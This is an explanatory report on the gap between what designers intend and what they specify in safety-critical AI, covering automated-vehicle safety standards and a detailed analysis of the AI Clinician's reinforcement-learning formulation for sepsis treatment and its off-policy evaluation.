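# The gap between intended and specified behaviour of AI systems in safety-critical use

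## What the gap is and where it comes from

In safety engineering, the semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what its specification explicitly requires. Engineers use the term for safety-critical systems, whose errors can injure or kill people. They have applied it mostly to automated vehicles and, more recently, to AI that advises doctors. A system with a wide gap may hurt someone even when its hardware and code work exactly as specified.

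Suppose a hospital wants software that tells nurses when a patient on a drip needs more fluid. The intention is to give each patient enough fluid, but not too much. A program can't run on an instruction that loose, so the designers write a specific rule, such as recommending another half litre if blood pressure stays below a set number and the fluid chart shows less going in than coming out. For most patients, the rule does what the designers intended. But people also lose water through the skin and the breath, and nobody can enter those losses in an electronic record. The chart also leaves out what a doctor notices on walking into the room, such as swollen legs. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this sort, in which a system working from the record might suggest more fluid for a patient whom a clinician could tell was already "waterlogged". The system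 would be following its rule, but the rule leaves out something that everyone on the ward takes for granted.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a specification as a detailed and definitive description of a system, which people use to develop or validate it. This report uses the term broadly. For an AI system, it may mean written requirements, the numerical reward that training pushes the system to maximise, the labels on its training examples, or instructions in plain language. Intentions are looser, since much of what people intend goes unstated and they may disagree with one another. A heart specialist and a kidney specialist, for example, may well want different amounts of fluid for the same patient. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) identifies competing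 objectives as a source of uncertainty in specifications.

The term entered this debate through the rather narrow problem of refining safety requirements for cars. Car makers break a broad safety goal down step by step into requirements on software and hardware, and at each step someone has to show that the detailed requirements together satisfy the broader one. In 2015 Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues argued in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* that automated driving makes this harder, because part of the task is only implicit. They described an increasing semantic gap and recommended more refinement steps. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish project on automated vehicles, explained why the steps are hard to check. A requirement's meaning depends on the component engineers assign it to as well as on its wording, so two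 levels of requirement can be difficult to compare or to combine in one logical argument.

Burton and colleagues, a team that included engineers, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, moved the gap to the top of that ladder. They defined it as the difference between implicit, ambiguous intentions and the explicit, concrete specification. They applied this definition to automated driving and to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and traced further gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability to the same causes. Where the gap sits affects the remedy, because extra refinement steps help when the top requirement is right and the errors arise between it and the code, but they cannot recover an intention that the top requirement leaves out.

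Papers do not all define the gap in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), on detecting inputs unlike those a system was built for, keeps the contrast between intended and specified functionality. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, contrasts implied functionality with *realised* functionality. The survey's definition does not distinguish a missing requirement from a failure to meet an existing one, a distinction the vehicle safety standards depend on.

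### Three causes

Burton and colleagues name three causes of the gap: the complexity of the domain, the complexity and limits of the system, and the transfer of decision authority from people to the system.

The operational domain is the setting and conditions in which a system has to work. To specify the right behaviour for every situation, designers need a description of those situations, and nobody can list all the ones that arise on a city street or in a hospital ward. Even where rules exist, they are hard to turn into rules for a machine. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left promptly, but not to "cut in". A learner driver can follow this, but a programmer needs to know how many metres count as cutting in at a given speed, in given weather and in front of a given type of vehicle. Under the Code,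 drivers also should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, which cannot become a machine's rule without assumptions about what the other driver will do. If an assumption is wrong, the safety argument based on it fails too. Abeywickrama and colleagues also point out that clinicians' expertise has historically not been codified, so in medicine there are often no written rules to start from, and it is hard even to list what a good diagnostic system should do. The domain also changes as new drugs and bacteria appear and people on the street adapt to driverless cars, so a specification that was complete at release would not stay complete.

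The system's complexity and limits also contribute to the gap. Intentions are about the world, such as that a patient should have enough fluid or a pedestrian should reach the kerb. A specification has to connect these aims to the inputs the system receives and the actions it can take. The drip program receives numbers, so its designers must turn a requirement about patients into one about numbers, which leaves out anything the numbers omit. To do this well, they would need to foresee how the system behaves across its inputs, and often they cannot. Burton and McDermid call a system complex when its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody would predict from knowing the parts and their interactions. Designers who cannot predict a behaviour will not think to prohibit it. Learning after release widens the gap further because, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance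 of AI and Autonomous Systems*, updating a model can also change its specification.

The transfer of decision authority from people to AI systems is perhaps the least obvious cause. As long as a person decides, designers can leave the hard cases out of the specification, because the person will deal with them. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers have long argued that a system is safe within stated operating conditions, and relied on someone such as a pilot to keep it out of extreme weather. Without the pilot, the system has to stay within those conditions itself, so the specification must cover how it does that and what it should do if it meets extreme weather anyway. Burton and colleagues describe a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and a solid line beside it. Human drivers may cross the line, against the letter of the law, to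 keep traffic moving, but it is unclear how to write that into a specification. They argue that the specification for a car with no backup driver has to cover every situation, including those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

A nurse who reads the recommendation and then checks the patient's legs closes the gap herself, but it stays open if the pump acts on the recommendation directly, or if she has twelve patients and stops checking.

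The causes also reinforce one another. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that engineers often turn to machine learning because the inputs are messy and incomplete, and that the learned components then add uncertainties of their own. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* reports something similar in deployed vehicles. Developers usually eliminate a known gap by adding a function or an operating mode for that case. But new rare cases keep appearing, and each dedicated fix makes the vehicle more complex and less flexible when the next one arises.

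### Hazards without a fault

Safety engineers have traditionally focused on the dangers of things breaking. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, takes this approach. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. This covers both broken wires and software bugs. Koopman and Widen point out the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

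The semantic gap is one reason that assumption can fail. ISO (2022) dealt with such failures in ISO 21448, a companion standard on what it calls the safety of the intended functionality. The standard covers hazards that arise even when the system has none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, and it sorts their origins into two kinds.

A *specification insufficiency* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a condition in the situation triggers it. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control that follows the vehicle in front too closely because its designers specified the following distance incompletely. Another is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. ISO's example is an emergency braking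 system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway.

The drip program can go wrong in all these ways. A stuck valve is a fault. A blood-pressure cuff that reads badly on a shivering patient is a performance insufficiency. If everything works but the rule doesn't account for swollen legs, that is a specification insufficiency, and the semantic gap produces the hazard only in this last case.

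ISO's vocabulary, however, defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", which makes the two sides of the gap identical by definition. A note adds only that the behaviour a developer specifies might not match what the driver expects. A specification can still be insufficient under the standard, but only if it contributes to a hazard, and the standard keeps the older definition of risk, which concerns harm to people. Engineers who follow the standard will therefore look for the part of the gap that can injure someone. A system that is useless, or does the wrong thing harmlessly, falls outside its scope.

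The standard may not handle even the injurious part of the gap well. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which proposes a way to refine the specification of driving behaviour according to risk, reports that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but no method for identifying specification insufficiencies. Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes engineers can reach a complete enough specification before deployment. Burton and McDermid add that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for undiscovered triggering conditions. In 2019, Burton and colleagues also found that work towards the standard concentrated on driver assistance, but that criticism no longer applies because the 2022 edition covers every level of driving automation.

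*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to the division itself because two frameworks with separate terminology take extra effort to keep consistent. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but says they need different measures. ISO's argument is stronger for specification insufficiencies, because engineers can find a departure from the specification by checking the product against it, but no such check can reveal a missing requirement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, argues more generally that if the specification permits the harm or omits the case, no test of the product against a stated property can detect the flaw, and only the owner of the requirement can resolve it.

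### Does learning remove the need to specify?

There is a serious argument that machine learning makes the whole difficulty obsolete. People have many skills they cannot put into words. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Polanyi's own example was a driver's skill, which schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, many people regard this as the main stumbling block of early AI, especially in perception.

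Machine learning seems to avoid the need to write down exactly what a system should do. In *Software 2.0*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the programmer states a goal instead of writing instructions, and a search finds a program that meets it. The goal might be to match a set of example inputs and outputs or to win at Go. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy speaks of programs "that we could never hope to write by hand". If nobody can define a pedestrian, developers could collect pictures of pedestrians and train a network on them. The network would then learn what people know without anyone having to spell it out.

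Machine learning suits functions that nobody can easily specify as "if X happens, then do Y", as Burton and colleagues accept. But they argue that the problem of writing a specification then becomes the problem of showing that the learned behaviour matches the intent. They imagine a classifier that gives an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a human and 67 per cent for a road sign. Anyone watching would call that wrong. To show that it will not happen on the road, engineers still have to specify how much the output may vary between nearly identical frames.

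Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why training data cannot serve as the specification. They ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?", and answer that rules can capture such a category only in part, so examples have to supply the rest. But a training set contains only some of the potentially infinite cases a specification covers, and those may not be representative. Even if they are, dangerous cases are often rare and so thinly covered, and road conditions may drift away from those in the data. Successful training also does not count as verification, because it fits the model to the same examples that would have to be used to check it.

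Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification limits the use of the software verification and testing methods listed in ISO 26262. They calculated the share of methods that remain usable, giving a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaging over the standard's four risk levels. With no specification, but with an implementation that people can interpret, the share is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, it is 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A neural network for spotting pedestrians lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. The figures show how well one standard's methods fit, but they don't directly measure how often a car will crash.

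Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if it is easier to recognise a right answer than to define one. This is true of pedestrians: as Salay and Czarnecki remark, every human is an expert on them, so people can judge any single case, and the remaining task is to cover enough cases. Karpathy, though an optimist, later described the same limit. Learning works best on verifiable tasks, where the system can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for each. Treating a sick patient is a poor fit for these conditions, because a doctor cannot return the patient to the starting state and try again, and even an expert may be unable to tell afterwards whether another dose would have been better.

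Newer AI can help write requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large general-purpose models to draft candidates from the regulations, operating procedures and incident reports where safety requirements are scattered. But it also describes a persistent "specification bottleneck", and it relies on consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review for validation. With a model's help, the drip designers may well remember swollen legs, but someone still has to decide what the software should do about them.

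### A difference of degree or of kind

The gap between intended and specified behaviour predates AI. The drip program has it, even though the program uses no machine learning. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that making a specification represent intent is to some extent a general problem with complex systems, and that engineers already have methods for it, from systematic review of requirements to field tests under representative conditions. They claim only that the problem is far harder when the environment is unpredictable and the system takes over more of the decisions.

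Rueß and Burton separate the difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the AI technique. An open-ended domain makes a task hard to specify whatever technique engineers use, whereas a neural network's sensitivity to small changes in its input comes from the technique. The transfer of decision authority also comes mostly from the task, but AI contributes by letting people hand over work they previously had to do themselves. On this view, AI widens a gap that ordinary software also has.

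The better argument for a difference in kind is that engineers have fewer ways to find the gap in an AI system. According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible human operator to fall back on, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, and a well-defined operating context, and current certification regimes require a correct and complete specification before operation. If an ordinary system is weak in one of these respects, engineers can rely on the others. A colleague can read the drip rule and ask about swollen legs, and if nobody does, the nurse may catch the error at the bedside. If a trained network replaces the rule and runs the pump unattended, the colleague has no line to question and there is no nurse to catch the error. The gap might even be smaller, since the network may have picked up patterns that the rule missed, but the hospital would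 be far less likely to find it before it affects a patient. Learning accounts for only part of this loss, because a handwritten rule that runs the pump unattended also removes the nurse's check, while a trained network keeps that check if the nurse compares its advice with the patient's condition.

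## How the AI Clinician turned sepsis treatment into a reward

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by a faulty response of the body to an infection. The guideline article *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) puts the worldwide toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. In severe cases the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and raise the blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the vessels. Both can do harm. Fluid can collect in the lungs and limbs, and there is some evidence that large volumes increase mortality. Vasopressors are powerful enough that, in the UK at least, patients receiving them need a bed in an intensive-care or high-dependency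 unit.

Doctors disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors. In the traditional approach, as Habli, Lawton and Porter describe it in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), the doctor sets a target for average blood pressure, usually above 65 millimetres of mercury, gives fluid until it brings no further improvement, and starts vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. The usual minimum is 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. Opinion has moved towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors, but the evidence has not settled the question. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) still suggest giving fluid first and adding vasopressors if the pressure stays low, but rate the certainty of the evidence for this as very low. After the first 30 millilitres per kilogram,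 they accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. They also say that a doctor may need to start both treatments at once in unstable shock, and should identify such shock by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin and an ashen appearance.

Doctors had no agreed dosing rule for sepsis that a programmer could implement. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists what was still unknown, including how much fluid an individual patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when to start them. The same researchers had published the AI Clinician the year before. They specified the outcome they wanted, survival, and used reinforcement learning to find doses that led to it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over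 time. The system normally learns by trial and error, which would be dangerous with real patients, so the AI Clinician learned from records of what doctors had already done. Its designers presented it as a proof of concept for software that would advise doctors, and said it was not ready for clinical use.

The AI Clinician's designers described treatment as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state, the future does not depend on earlier states (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). To use the model, the designers had to decide what would count as a state, an action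 and a reward on an intensive-care ward.

### Patients as states

The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis at a teaching hospital in Boston, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. For each patient, the designers took up to 72 hours of records around the estimated onset of sepsis and extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors already given. They divided each record into four-hour windows, averaging repeated readings such as heart rate and adding up quantities such as urine output. A twenty-minute collapse in blood pressure might barely change the four-hour average.

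Next, a clustering algorithm sorted all these windows into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state. The designers added two final states, death and discharge. The number of groups was a compromise, because more states would describe patients more precisely but leave fewer examples of each to learn from. Above about 1,000 states, the designers found that many had too few examples.

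A doctor decides from the patient's history, a physical examination and the recorded numbers, but the AI Clinician has only the numbers, as Burton and colleagues point out. Like the drip program, it has no input for swollen legs, mottled skin or uncharted fluid losses. A doctor may also doubt a number, which the AI Clinician is not equipped to do. Habli and colleagues give the example of a wildly abnormal blood result, which a clinician might ignore because someone could have mishandled the sample. The designers capped implausible values, but a cap cannot identify a wrong result within the plausible range.

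The model leaves out the course of the illness. Two patients can have the same readings at noon, and so be in the same state, though one's blood pressure has climbed steadily since morning and the other's has been falling for hours. Burton and colleagues also say that the model ignores the patient's history, which is slightly too strong, since existing illnesses and the running fluid balance are among its 48 variables.

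### Doses as actions

For every four-hour window, the designers recorded the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. They divided each into five levels, with one for no treatment and four bands that each held a quarter of the remaining doses. Combining the fluid and vasopressor levels gives 25 possible actions. The fluid bands are 1 to 50 millilitres, 50 to 180, 180 to 530, and above 530. Giving 600 millilitres therefore counts as the same action as giving two litres, although the two are very different for a patient with a weak heart. When the system recommends a band, it suggests the band's median dose.

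The list leaves out antibiotics, surgery to remove the source of infection, and ventilation. The designers explained that including every treatment would have required a much larger dataset, and Burton and colleagues think the narrow focus is probably an advantage. Leaving out the nurse is harder to defend on those grounds. Doctors set the general plan, but nurses make the minute-by-minute changes, and a four-hour total doesn't specify whether the fluid is given over twenty minutes or over the whole period. Burton and colleagues assume that the bedside nurse would also choose the exact dose within a band. The model doesn't account for the nurse's discretion, which could correct a bad recommendation or spoil a good one.

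The designers built in one restriction for safety. The system could choose only from actions that doctors had taken reasonably often in a given state, and the designers discarded any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records. This rules out doses that no doctor would give. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the patients in that state had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, therefore, the system recommended an action that at most 5 per cent of patients had received.

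In practice, a patient's fluid and vasopressor doses usually change little from one window to the next, and doctors adjust vasopressors gradually. The AI Clinician's reward doesn't penalise abrupt changes, so the recommended dose can jump when a patient moves from one state to another. Jia and colleagues identified sudden changes in vasopressor dose as a major clinical hazard and redesigned a later reinforcement-learning model for sepsis to reduce them. But copying all of doctors' steadiness would not necessarily be right. Some of it is caution, and some is what Habli and colleagues call clinical inertia, leaving a treatment alone when the patient's condition has changed. They add that it is unclear whether such inertia is always harmful.

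### Survival as the reward

Each patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, or −100 if the patient had died. The reward at every earlier step was zero.

The designers had a good reason to leave blood pressure, which doctors usually try to correct, out of the reward. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not improve survival, and sometimes worsened it. They say experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good", which a reward for higher blood pressure would have trained the system to do. They chose long-term survival because "this is what matters to patients".

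Patients care about more than surviving to day 90. The reward is +100 for a patient who walks out of hospital after a week, for one who leaves on permanent dialysis, and for one who dies on day 91. Because the reward arrives at the end of the 72-hour record, a death on day 5 and a death on day 85 can also carry the same penalty.

When doctors withdraw treatment from a dying patient, they are no longer trying to prolong life, so a system trained to maximise survival would learn the wrong lesson from their decisions. The designers therefore excluded patients whose records suggested withdrawal. They also changed the reward for a second set of records, which they used for testing. Those records had no 90-day figures, so the designers counted deaths in hospital instead. The two measures differed considerably in the Boston records, where 11.3 per cent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 per cent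 died within 90 days.

With states, actions and a reward in place, the aim can be stated exactly. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is its expected discounted return:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ ]

Here s is the patient's current state, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards after the next two four-hour steps, and n is the number of steps until the record ends. The designers set the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, at 0.99. E is the expected value, the average over all the courses the illness might take if the patient starts in s and every dose follows the policy.

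In the AI Clinician, every reward except the last is zero, so the discounted sum equals its final term. For a full record of 18 steps, that term is 0.99¹⁷ × 100, or about 84, for a patient who survives and −84 for one who dies. Discounting makes only a modest difference, as the designers intended. Without it, the value of a state would be 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the patient's chance of survival, so a state from which 80 per cent of patients survive would have a value of 60.

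To find the best policy, the designers first estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If 200 patients in a state had received a certain action and 50 of them had moved to some other state, the probability of that move was 0.25. They then used a method called policy iteration. It starts from a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. Next it scores each action a in each state:

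Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it, R(s′) is the reward for arriving there, and V(s′) is its value. In each state the method switches to the action with the highest score, recalculates the values under the new policy, and repeats until no switch would improve the result. On average, the final policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors in the records gave. Its designers estimated from those records that patients would do better under the policy than under the doctors, but critics dispute this.

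### Two patients in one state

Suppose a woman and a man, both aged 70, are on their second day in intensive care. Their blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and blood results are nearly the same, and both charts show two litres more fluid going in than coming out. The clustering algorithm puts them in the same state. But the woman sweated heavily overnight before her fever broke this morning. She lost much of those two litres, and her mouth is dry. The man has sweated very little, and his legs, already swollen when he arrived, have swollen further. A doctor who examined them might well give her more fluid and him a vasopressor.

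A policy picks one action per state, so the AI Clinician must recommend the same treatment for both patients. Its choice depends on the other patients in that state. Suppose, using invented figures, that three quarters of them were dry, like the woman, and a quarter were overloaded with fluid, like the man. A large dose of fluid gives a dry patient a 90 per cent chance of survival and an overloaded patient 60 per cent, while a vasopressor with little fluid gives either of them 80 per cent. If doctors had chosen between the two treatments at random, 82.5 per cent of the patients who received fluid would have survived, against 80 per cent of those who received the vasopressor. Without discounting, the expected reward is 65 for fluid and 60 for the vasopressor. The policy therefore recommends fluid for both patients, which gives the man a 60 per cent chance of survival instead of the 80 per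 cent he would have had with the vasopressor.

If half the patients in that state had been overloaded with fluid, average survival with more fluid would have been only 75 per cent. The policy would then have recommended the vasopressor for both patients, lowering the woman's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The same design can therefore recommend different treatments for the same patient, depending on which other patients were in the hospital's records.

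Doctors don't choose treatments at random, which makes the problem worse. The doctors in the records could see their patients' legs, but the records contain their doses without the observations that explained them. If the doctors gave fluid only to dry patients, the records would show 90 per cent survival with fluid and 80 per cent with the vasopressor, and fluid would look better however many patients were overloaded.

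The policy does what its specification requires. It chooses the action with the highest expected return for the recorded state. In ISO's vocabulary for vehicles, the problem is a specification insufficiency rather than a malfunction. Komorowski and colleagues checked the transition probabilities by generating 2.5 million artificial patient records from the model, following the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate came within a tenth of a percentage point of the real one, which is good evidence that the averages are right. But this check would not have caught the problem, because the averages in this example are right too. The error lies in applying them to a man who differs from most of the other patients in his state.

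### Where the omissions come from

Burton and colleagues attribute the AI Clinician's gap to the same three causes as they do for cars. One is the complexity of the domain, in which they include disagreement over best practice, differences in patients' earlier care, and the nurse's authority over what the patient is actually given. These would exist whatever software the hospital used. The choice of survival as the only outcome probably belongs with them, because people weigh a longer life against a more disabled one differently, and a better algorithm would not settle whose view the designers should adopt.

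Three of the gaps come from the system's own limits. It cannot examine the patient because it takes its input from the electronic record, and it ignores the course of the illness because its mathematics discards the past. It also lacks the steadiness of real dosing. Burton and colleagues say that it could not have learned this with the methods its designers used, so someone would have had to program it in. Unrecorded fluid losses are harder to classify. They are part of the domain, because no one on the ward can measure them well, but they cause harm because the system has no substitute for looking at the patient.

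The third cause, the transfer of decision authority, means someone now has to write down how much weight to give swollen legs against low blood pressure. Designers cannot recover that rule simply by asking doctors and nurses. Burton and colleagues warn that their explanations of a decision may be rationalisations after the fact. Since the AI Clinician only gives advice, the doctor can still consider what it leaves out, if she doesn't come to rely on it too much.

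The simplifications still have advantages. A Markov decision process is easier to explain than most alternatives, and fewer inputs mean fewer things can go wrong. Burton and colleagues argue that the gap arose when the intention to treat and cure the patient was translated into a specification to take actions that probably lead to higher-scoring states.

### Shorter steps and longer memories

Most later researchers kept the original formulation. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) also uses four-hour windows, 25 actions and a single reward at the end, but scales that reward to plus or minus 1. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called the four-hour step "quite coarse"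 and described it as a trade-off between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

Grouping records into time windows may do more damage than the researchers expected. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied insulin dosing, where the problem is easy to see. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at ten past one and raises the insulin at twenty past. If both events fall in the same window and researchers pair the window's doses with its own measurements, some of those measurements may already reflect the doses. Researchers can avoid this by using measurements from the previous window instead, but then the high reading appears to come after the insulin, as if the insulin had caused it. In real intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70 per cent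 of the paired measurements and adjustments that shared a window.

They then trained three kinds of algorithm on data from 30 simulated diabetic patients and tested the policies on the simulator. Every policy trained with four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from, and up to 60 per cent worse than policies trained on the original timings. Two of the three algorithms clearly beat that clinician when trained on the original timings.

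Evaluating the policies on the windowed records hid the problem, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The simulator is simpler than a real ward, and its clinician made decisions at random intervals, whereas real staff act faster when a patient deteriorates. The effect may therefore differ in size for sepsis, but the reversal of cause and effect appeared in real records.

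The evidence for sepsis itself is weaker. Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the clinicians' own record scored 94.09. In one training set-up, one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. On test data cut into one-hour steps, for example, the two-hour policy scored 96.26 and the eight-hour policy 93.33, though the margins of error overlap. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored within about half a point of one another. The pattern changed in a second set-up, which estimated the clinicians' habits differently. Sun and Tang had no simulator and could judge the policies only from past records, the kind of check that gave misleading results in the diabetes study. The small differences they found are therefore weak evidence that long steps are harmless.

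Missing information about the course of illness is easier to restore. Sun and Tang used a neural network that condenses all of a patient's earlier measurements and treatments into the current state. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which builds a sepsis adviser from a language model, includes treatment history among the state variables but keeps the grid of 25 doses. A system with such a state could in principle distinguish the woman whose fever broke this morning from a patient who never had one. It would still lack the information that the man's legs are swollen unless someone had recorded it.

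### Rewards for more than survival

A single reward at the end gives the system little information about which of 18 decisions helped. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces it with a running reward based on the SOFA score, a standard measure of how badly the organs are failing. It also replaces the dose bands with continuous doses and adds oxygen as a third treatment. The system gets feedback throughout the stay, but this brings back the old objection that a treatment that improves a score today may not help the patient survive.

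*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) instead based the reward on doctors' discharge summaries. A language model used the summaries to score each intensive-care stay from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, 3 for survival with severe lasting complications, 4 for partial recovery and 5 for a good recovery. Three clinicians checked 150 summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

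The researchers then trained a reward function on pairs of stays with different scores. If R(A) is the total reward over stay A and R(B) the total over stay B, the function gives the probability that A went better as

P(A better than B) = exp(R(A)) / [ exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) ]

Training uses scores for whole stays to set a reward for each four-hour step. It adjusts the rewards for individual states and doses until stays with higher scores tend to have higher total rewards.

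Tan and colleagues tested the resulting policy by checking whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were close to its recommendations. The link with deaths was about as strong as for a policy trained on survival alone, and the link with recovery was stronger. Each standard deviation of disagreement with the new policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. Records from Amsterdam showed weaker versions of these patterns. But doctors may depart from a policy because a patient is doing badly in ways the record omits, and the researchers say their results show association, not cause. They also report that agreement with the policy was associated with lower doses. This may be partly automatic, because if a policy tends to recommend low doses, high doses will be far from its recommendations.

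The new reward covers more of what doctors intend, but it contains judgements that the old one avoided. Under the language model's instructions, dialysis that began during the stay and continues at discharge strongly favours a score of 3, while long-standing dialysis should not lower the score by itself. A sudden, possibly preventable death gets a 1, and a prolonged, expected death gets a 2. This may be a fair way to grade care, but as a reward it favours a slow death over a quick one, and many patients and families would disagree with that preference.

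The summaries affect only the reward, and only during training. To recommend a dose, the policy again uses 48 variables from the structured record, in four-hour steps, and chooses among 25 actions. A discharge summary that mentions the man's swollen legs might later lower the score for his stay, but the policy would have had no information about them when it recommended the fluid.

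## Testing the AI Clinician's advice without following it

After training, the AI Clinician had a recommended dose for every state, but nobody had treated patients by those recommendations. The direct test would be to follow the advice for some patients and count the deaths, but no hospital could justify that without prior evidence that the advice was safe. The designers therefore used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from records of decisions made under another policy, in this case the treatment decisions of the doctors in the records.

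Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that applied reinforcement learning to existing healthcare data. In 45 of them, the researchers tested their policies only on past records. Two studies used a simulator, and three included a trial with people.

### How old records can score a new policy

One approach is simulation. The designers had already estimated how likely each dose was to move a patient from one state to another, so they could follow imaginary patients through the model under the new policy and average the rewards. But they had chosen the policy because it scored well in that same model, with the same errors. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem with a similar policy for sepsis. Three of the AI Clinician's designers worked on that paper.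 With the discounting used there, a score of about 50 would mean that every patient survived. The paper's model predicted 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

Importance sampling uses what happened to real patients instead. Researchers look for records in which doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and give them extra weight to stand in for the rest. For N patients, the estimate is

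V̂ = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

where Rₙ is the total reward for patient n and wₙ is the weight of that patient's record. The weight is a product of ratios, one for each step t:

wₙ = Π [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the patient's state and aₜ is the action the doctors took. The top of the ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose that action in that state, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, the top is 1 when the doctors' action matches and 0 when it doesn't. A single mismatch makes the whole product zero, so the patient drops out of the estimate.

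Suppose every record has five steps, and at each step doctors chose the recommended action 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all five match is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so a matching record gets a weight of 1/0.1⁵, or 100,000. In a database of 100,000 such records, we would expect one match. If that patient survived, for a reward of 100, the estimate would be 100,000 × 100 / 100,000 = 100, the highest possible value. If the patient died, it would be −100. Two matching survivors would give 200, which no policy could achieve, and no matches would give zero. The estimates would be correct on average over many such databases, but an estimate from any single database is nearly useless. On their sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that such estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100.

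Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's designers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ

This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias. If only one record matches, the estimate still depends entirely on that patient and only looks more plausible.

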